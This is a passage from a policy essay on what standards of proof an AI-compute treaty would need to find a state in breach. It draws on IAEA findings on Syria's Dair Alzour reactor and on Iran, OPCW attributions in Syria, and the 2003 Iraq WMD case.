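Rising thresholds have problems too. States could make weak accusations to look inside a rival's data centres, so the treaty would need neutral inspectors and some limit on requests. States might also request too few inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the state that requested it. States also usually decide on countermeasures themselves, so the Court might apply the highest threshold only after the countermeasures had caused damage.

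Even so, using more than one threshold is the most convincing option, because no single threshold could be both low enough to permit an inspection and high enough to prevent a reckless punishment.

### A case that is 84 per cent likely

Suppose the evidence against State B makes the whole accusation 84 per cent likely. This is close to the figure in the data centre example before B refused an inspection, but that figure was only the probability that a site above the limit existed.

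| Threshold | Does 84 per cent meet it? |
|---|---|
| 91%, because a false finding is ten times as bad | No |
| 50%, because the errors are equally bad | Yes |
| 20%, because a missed breach is four times as bad | Yes |
| Fully conclusive evidence | No, because there is about a one in six chance that B is innocent |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Probably, unless the judges want about 90% |
| Balance of probabilities | Yes |
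| Rising thresholds | Yes for an inspection, probably for a finding of breach, no for countermeasures |

An inspection would be especially valuable at this point because either result would make the decision easier. If inspectors would miss a forbidden programme 10 per cent of the time, and would never report one that did not exist, a clean result would reduce the odds of a breach from 84:16 to 8.4:16, a probability of about 34 per cent. If they found the programme, the Court would have the direct evidence it had lacked.

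### The Syrian reactor

No international body has ruled on a secret AI programme, but several have ruled on secret weapons programmes. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, that it said was a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Syria said it was a non-nuclear military installation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states have declared their nuclear material and facilities, had to determine which account was right.

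According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), Syria had cleared and levelled the site by the end of October 2007. Inspectors visited in June 2008 but got no further co-operation on the building after that. They had to rely on three main kinds of evidence:

- **The building.** Its size and layout resembled those of a North Korean reactor at Yongbyon.
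- **The water supply.** Syria said that the pumps by the river served a civilian treatment plant 5 km away. But no pipe connected them to that plant until after the bombing, and they could have cooled a reactor of the alleged size.
- **Uranium particles.** Syria said they came from Israel's missiles. Their shape and distribution made this improbable.

The IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor and that Syria should have declared it. The agency explained in a footnote that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is impossible, so it must draw "reasonable" inferences from all the available information. It declined to assess three other sites that might have been connected to the building because it had too little information about them.

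On 9 June 2011 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Syria in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council. Crail, in *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, reports that only 17 of the board's 35 members voted in favour, while 6 voted against and 11 abstained. Diplomats from some of the abstaining states objected that "very likely" was not definitive, and had doubts about intelligence supplied by other governments. One called the legal basis "fragile" and said that if there had ever been a threat, the Israelis had destroyed it.

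Russia and China had voted against the referral, and the Carnegie Endowment (2011) correctly expected the Security Council to do nothing. It also noted that the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, had not requested a *special inspection*, which the agency may seek when ordinary access is inadequate. Bruno Pellaud, a former IAEA official, told Crail that the referral would have been much stronger if Syria had refused one. The agency had used this power only twice, once at Romania's invitation and once in North Korea, which refused.

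The answer came 15 years later, after Bashar al-Assad's government fell. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Syria's new government told the IAEA about another hidden site in July 2026. Inspectors had to break through walls to reach about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. They also uncovered cooling equipment at Dair Alzour that was consistent with a reactor. *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the IAEA as "able to establish" that Assad's government had failed to report the reactor and a fuel plant. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency still described the building as "very likely" a reactor. The Board ended the finding of non-compliance by consensus in September 2026.

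The 2011 conclusion was therefore right, although one correct answer does not prove that "very likely" is always a sufficient standard. The abstaining diplomat had a reasonable argument that M was low because the reactor was gone, but the uranium remained. Natural uranium metal cannot fuel a bomb directly, but a secret programme could have used it to make plutonium, so destroying the reactor did not end the danger. Similarly, destroying a data centre would not necessarily eliminate copies of a model or chips stored elsewhere.

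### The finding against Iran

The Board's finding against Iran concerned a different kind of breach. In its resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the IAEA Board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to co-operate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Inspectors had found processed uranium at undeclared places. Iran had cleaned up locations and given no technically credible explanation.

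The resolution does not name a standard of proof. The Board could make its central finding without inferring anything about weapons, because the agency could document its own unanswered questions. The Board added that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons, which is very different from finding that it had. As DW reported, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, which left 19 in favour.

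Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) reports. The United States also struck them that month, and Iran then suspended co-operation and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. A year later, the IAEA's Board complained in its resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) that the agency still could not verify material that Iran had previously declared. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), this material included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

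In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action there unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. Earlier United Nations sanctions had returned in 2025. Iran's ambassador said that the American and Israeli strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible".

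Even a carefully limited finding can come just before a war, and an attack can leave inspectors knowing less than before. The timing does not show that the finding caused the war, since Israel could hardly have planned such an attack overnight.

The error-cost formula assumes that a correct finding does no harm, which looks doubtful after Iran. If a correct finding does some harm, C, the threshold becomes F ÷ (F + M − C), as long as C is less than M. If F and M are equal and C is half as large, the threshold rises from 50 to about 67 per cent. An AI treaty that provided for a peaceful response to a finding would reduce C, making a lower threshold easier to defend.

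### Chemical attacks in Syria

A team at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) identifies who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", and it cannot itself make a final finding that a state has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention. In its first report, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017 (OPCW, 2020). It thought such operations must have followed orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it could not identify the specific chain of command, even on this relatively low standard.

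The team still uses the same standard. In its fifth report, the OPCW (2026) concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder near a hospital at Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people whom the investigators could name and affecting dozens more.

The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the 2020 conclusion as the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. According to Rudaw, criminal trials of those responsible were less likely because Russia had blocked Security Council attempts to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court. Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors found a large cache of undeclared chemical weapons and documents after Assad fell. The cache confirms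 that Assad's government had concealed part of its arsenal, but it does not prove who carried out each attack.

Reasonable grounds were enough to name a suspect and impose a limited penalty within the organisation. A similar standard could justify an AI inspection or the temporary loss of voting rights in an AI treaty's governing body, but it would be a poor basis for measures that are harder to reverse.

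### The false case against Iraq

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, no court or treaty body ruled that Iraq had forbidden weapons. An American intelligence assessment of October 2002 expressed "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, and in February 2003 the United States presented the accusation to the Security Council as fact. There was no agreed standard of proof, and no independent body had to decide whether the evidence was sufficient.

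United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. In March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The American-led invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its main stocks in 1991.

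The accusation had seemed plausible because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before and had obstructed earlier inspectors. This history raised the prior probability that the accusation was true, and analysts interpreted ambiguous evidence in light of it. Some thought, for example, that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the IAEA concluded that the tubes were for rockets. A large order of chips could similarly look suspicious if the buyer had cheated before.

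The Iraq war is a strong argument for demanding fully conclusive evidence before any severe response, and for letting inspectors finish first. When the invasion began, the inspectors' work was already making the accusation less likely to be true. A high standard of proof would not have prevented the war, however, because the United States did not wait for anyone to apply it.

The cases of Iraq and the Syrian reactor differed more in who had checked the evidence than in how confident the accusers were. In Syria, the IAEA had taken its own samples, bought its own radar image and examined the pumps itself. Even with an ideal threshold, an AI treaty that relied entirely on the accuser's intelligence services for evidence would risk repeating the mistake over Iraq.

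### Making the obligation easier to prove

The drafters could also change what the accuser has to prove. In 2011 the IAEA's Board did not have to decide whether Syria wanted nuclear weapons, because Syria had a duty to declare a reactor even while it was under construction. According to Liechtenstein, Rafael Grossi, the agency's current head, said in 2026 that the reactor's design was very efficient at producing material for weapons, but that "intentions cannot be judged".

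None of these bodies dealt with AI, but their approach could work for it. If a treaty required states to declare every large data centre, whoever ran it, State A would have to prove only that a site existed and exceeded the size limit, since State B's list would show whether the site had been declared. If A is 90 per cent certain of each of these two facts, and they are independent, it is 81 per cent certain of the breach. If it instead had to prove all four elements of a secret programme, with the same certainty about each and the same independence, it would be only 66 per cent certain. Evidence of the same quality could therefore meet a 75 per cent threshold for the undeclared data centre but not for the secret programme.

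A duty to admit inspectors would be easier still to enforce, because proving a breach would only require showing that inspectors requested access and were refused. The treaty would need to specify which reasons for refusal were acceptable. Syria claimed that it owed the IAEA no further information about Dair Alzour because the site was military, although its safeguards agreement had no such exception. An AI treaty should expressly address military sites. It should also say what happens when access is dangerous, or states will repeat Iran's argument about bombed facilities.

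If a treaty required states to prevent companies from building forbidden AI, an accuser would not have to prove that the government directed a company. Bosnia similarly established that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica without proving that Serbia directed it. But the Court might still require proof that a company had built the forbidden AI. The drafters could avoid this by requiring governments to license large data centres and check them regularly. A state that did neither would be in breach even if no company on its territory had broken the rules.

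A ruling that B breached these duties, for example by failing to declare a site, would not establish the most serious allegation, that B trained a forbidden model. B may have hidden a data centre because it was training such a model there, or because the army used it to break codes. It may have refused an inspection to protect a company's trade secrets. A government that cited the ruling as proof of forbidden AI would be making the same mistake as one that treated the Board's 2025 finding as proof of an Iranian bomb.

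The remedy should match what the accuser has proved. For an undeclared site, it could be an order to declare the site, open it and accept extra inspections for some years. But if the penalties for secrecy are too mild, a cheating state will prefer them to being caught with a forbidden model. The treaty could therefore increase the penalties for as long as the site stays closed. An innocent state could end them by admitting neutral inspectors, but a guilty one would have to expose its programme or shut it down.

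Declarations would also miss anything below the size limit. A state could divide its chips among many small buildings and connect them, although this might make training slower and more expensive. A much lower limit would cover thousands of ordinary data centres, and inspectors would spend most of their time on lawful businesses.
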